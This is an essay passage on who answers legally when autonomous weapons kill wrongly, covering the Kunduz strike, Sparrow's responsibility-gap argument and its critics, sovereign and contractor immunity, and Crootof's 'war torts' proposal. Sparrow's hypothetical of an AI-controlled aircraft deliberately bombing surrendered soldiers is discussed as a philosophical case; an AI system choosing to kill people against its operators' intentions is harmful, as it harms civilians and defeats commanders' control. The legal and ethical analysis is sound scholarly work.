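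This difficulty predates autonomous weapons. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Its crew and commanders had mistaken the hospital for another building. The US military disciplined 16 people and accepted that some of them had broken the law of war, but it prosecuted nobody, reasoning that the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

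The state would find it harder to deny responsibility, because it answers under international law for violations by its armed forces. It could not blame the drone, because its own officers sent it. But if those officers took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, there may be no violation. If there was a violation, the state normally owes reparation to the other state, not to the drivers' families. The manufacturer, like other makers of AI systems, might be liable for carelessness or a defective product, unless a special defence for military suppliers protects it.

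### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that sometimes nobody could fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon did. He imagined an aircraft under the control of an AI system that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. His argument runs as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly answer for wrongful deaths.
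2. If a weapon chooses its own targets, the candidates are the people who designed it, the commander who sent it and the weapon itself.
3. The designers cannot fairly answer if they warned that it might choose wrongly, or if it learned from experience in ways they could not predict.
4. The commander cannot fairly answer for a choice he neither controlled nor could predict.
5. The weapon cannot answer, because nobody can punish a machine.
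6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow compared these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control them fully but are too young to be held responsible themselves.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller disputed the first premise in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). People accept that a bridge built to a reasonable standard will occasionally fail with nobody to blame, and they argued that societies can set a tolerable failure rate for weapons in the same way. The comparison works only partly, because the people who cross a bridge benefit from it and belong to the society that set the standard, while the aid drivers had no say in how many mistakes the air force would tolerate.

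The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. Ceballos neither controlled nor predicted which boy would open his garage, yet no judge thought it unfair to hold him responsible, because he had chosen to leave a gun that would shoot whoever came. A commander who releases a weapon knowing he cannot predict its targets makes a similar choice. Under the ICRC's reading of the law, he acts unlawfully by releasing it, because he cannot judge whether all its possible strikes would be lawful. The case against him is stronger when the weapon is less predictable.

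This reply does not cover a case in which a careful commander uses a weapon that passed years of demanding tests, and it still bombs the surrendering soldiers. Blaming him would be unfair, as Sparrow thought. An artillery shell can also land in the wrong place through nobody's fault, but Sparrow could answer that the shell did not choose its target. That difference matters when looking for someone who deserves punishment, but much less to a widow who needs money, because a state can pay her without anyone deserving blame. His argument therefore shows at most that there may be nobody who deserves punishment. Using the weapon may still be justified if it spares enough people whom human soldiers would have killed by mistake.

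### Why injured civilians can seldom sue

In practice the widow may get nothing, because most courts will not hear her claim. If she sues at home, the foreign state will usually have immunity, which stops one country's courts from trying claims against another. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 2012 that Germany was immune from Italian lawsuits over forced labour and massacres in the Second World War, even though the acts were grave violations and many took place in Italy. The International Court hears disputes only between states, so she could not bring her claim there herself.

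A victim who sues in the attacker's courts faces that country's limits on claims against its government. The US Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but it excludes injuries suffered abroad and those arising from the military's combatant activities in time of war. In Britain, the government can invoke combat immunity against negligence claims over decisions made during combat.

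Suing the manufacturer may not help either. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine co-pilot who drowned when his helicopter crashed into the sea sued over an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the water pressure. The US Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that only the supplier knew about.

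The manufacturer of the drone might struggle to use this defence. The Pentagon may have required the drone to recognise trucks 99% of the time, but that requirement leaves the design to the supplier. Nobody specified the combination of learned settings that made the drone mistake an aid lorry for a target.

But a second defence is available for weapons used in combat. On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Its crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter and reported that it was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis air-defence system had recorded it climbing. Relatives sued both the government and the companies that built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeal court dismissed all the claims. It held that the military owed the passengers no duty of care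 in combat, and that letting relatives sue the suppliers would indirectly create such a duty. American judges have since disagreed about how far the protection extends, particularly where a contractor ignored the military's instructions.

Some families do receive money, but as a favour or through diplomacy. After the Kunduz attack the US military offered about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each injured. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case over the airliner, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians on board without admitting liability.

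### Paying without proof of a crime

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof pointed out that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so no one would be guilty of a war crime. She thought a ban unlikely to succeed and possibly harmful, so she proposed a law of "war torts", under which the state using the weapon would answer for serious violations of the law of war whether or not any individual was at fault. A second article, *War Torts* (2022), extended the idea to all weapons and to lawful attacks, so that a state would also pay when a proportionate attack killed civilians.

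Her proposal makes the state pay for wrong strikes because the state can see how often they happen across all its operations. If a drone picks the wrong target once in 200 strikes, an officer who orders one strike takes a 0.5% risk and may not be reckless. A state that orders 2,000 strikes can expect about ten wrong ones, but under present law it may owe nothing for any of them. If it had to pay for all ten, it would have a reason to improve the software or use the drone less.

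One objection is that payment could look like a licence to kill civilians, which rich countries could afford to use more than poor ones. But war crimes would still be crimes, and states that pay nothing now already have something close to that licence for free. A harder objection is that the states that would owe the most would have to agree to pay. They would owe less under the 2016 version, because it covers only violations, but a family would have to prove that a strike was unlawful, using targeting records that the military keeps secret. Paying for lawful harm too would remove most of that burden.

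In December 2025 more than thirty countries and the European Union signed a convention to create a claims commission for people harmed by Russia's war in Ukraine. Because the invasion was unlawful, a claimant may not have to show that a particular strike broke the law of war or establish whether a person or a machine chose the target. Russia did not sign, and the convention did not settle where the money for compensation would come from.
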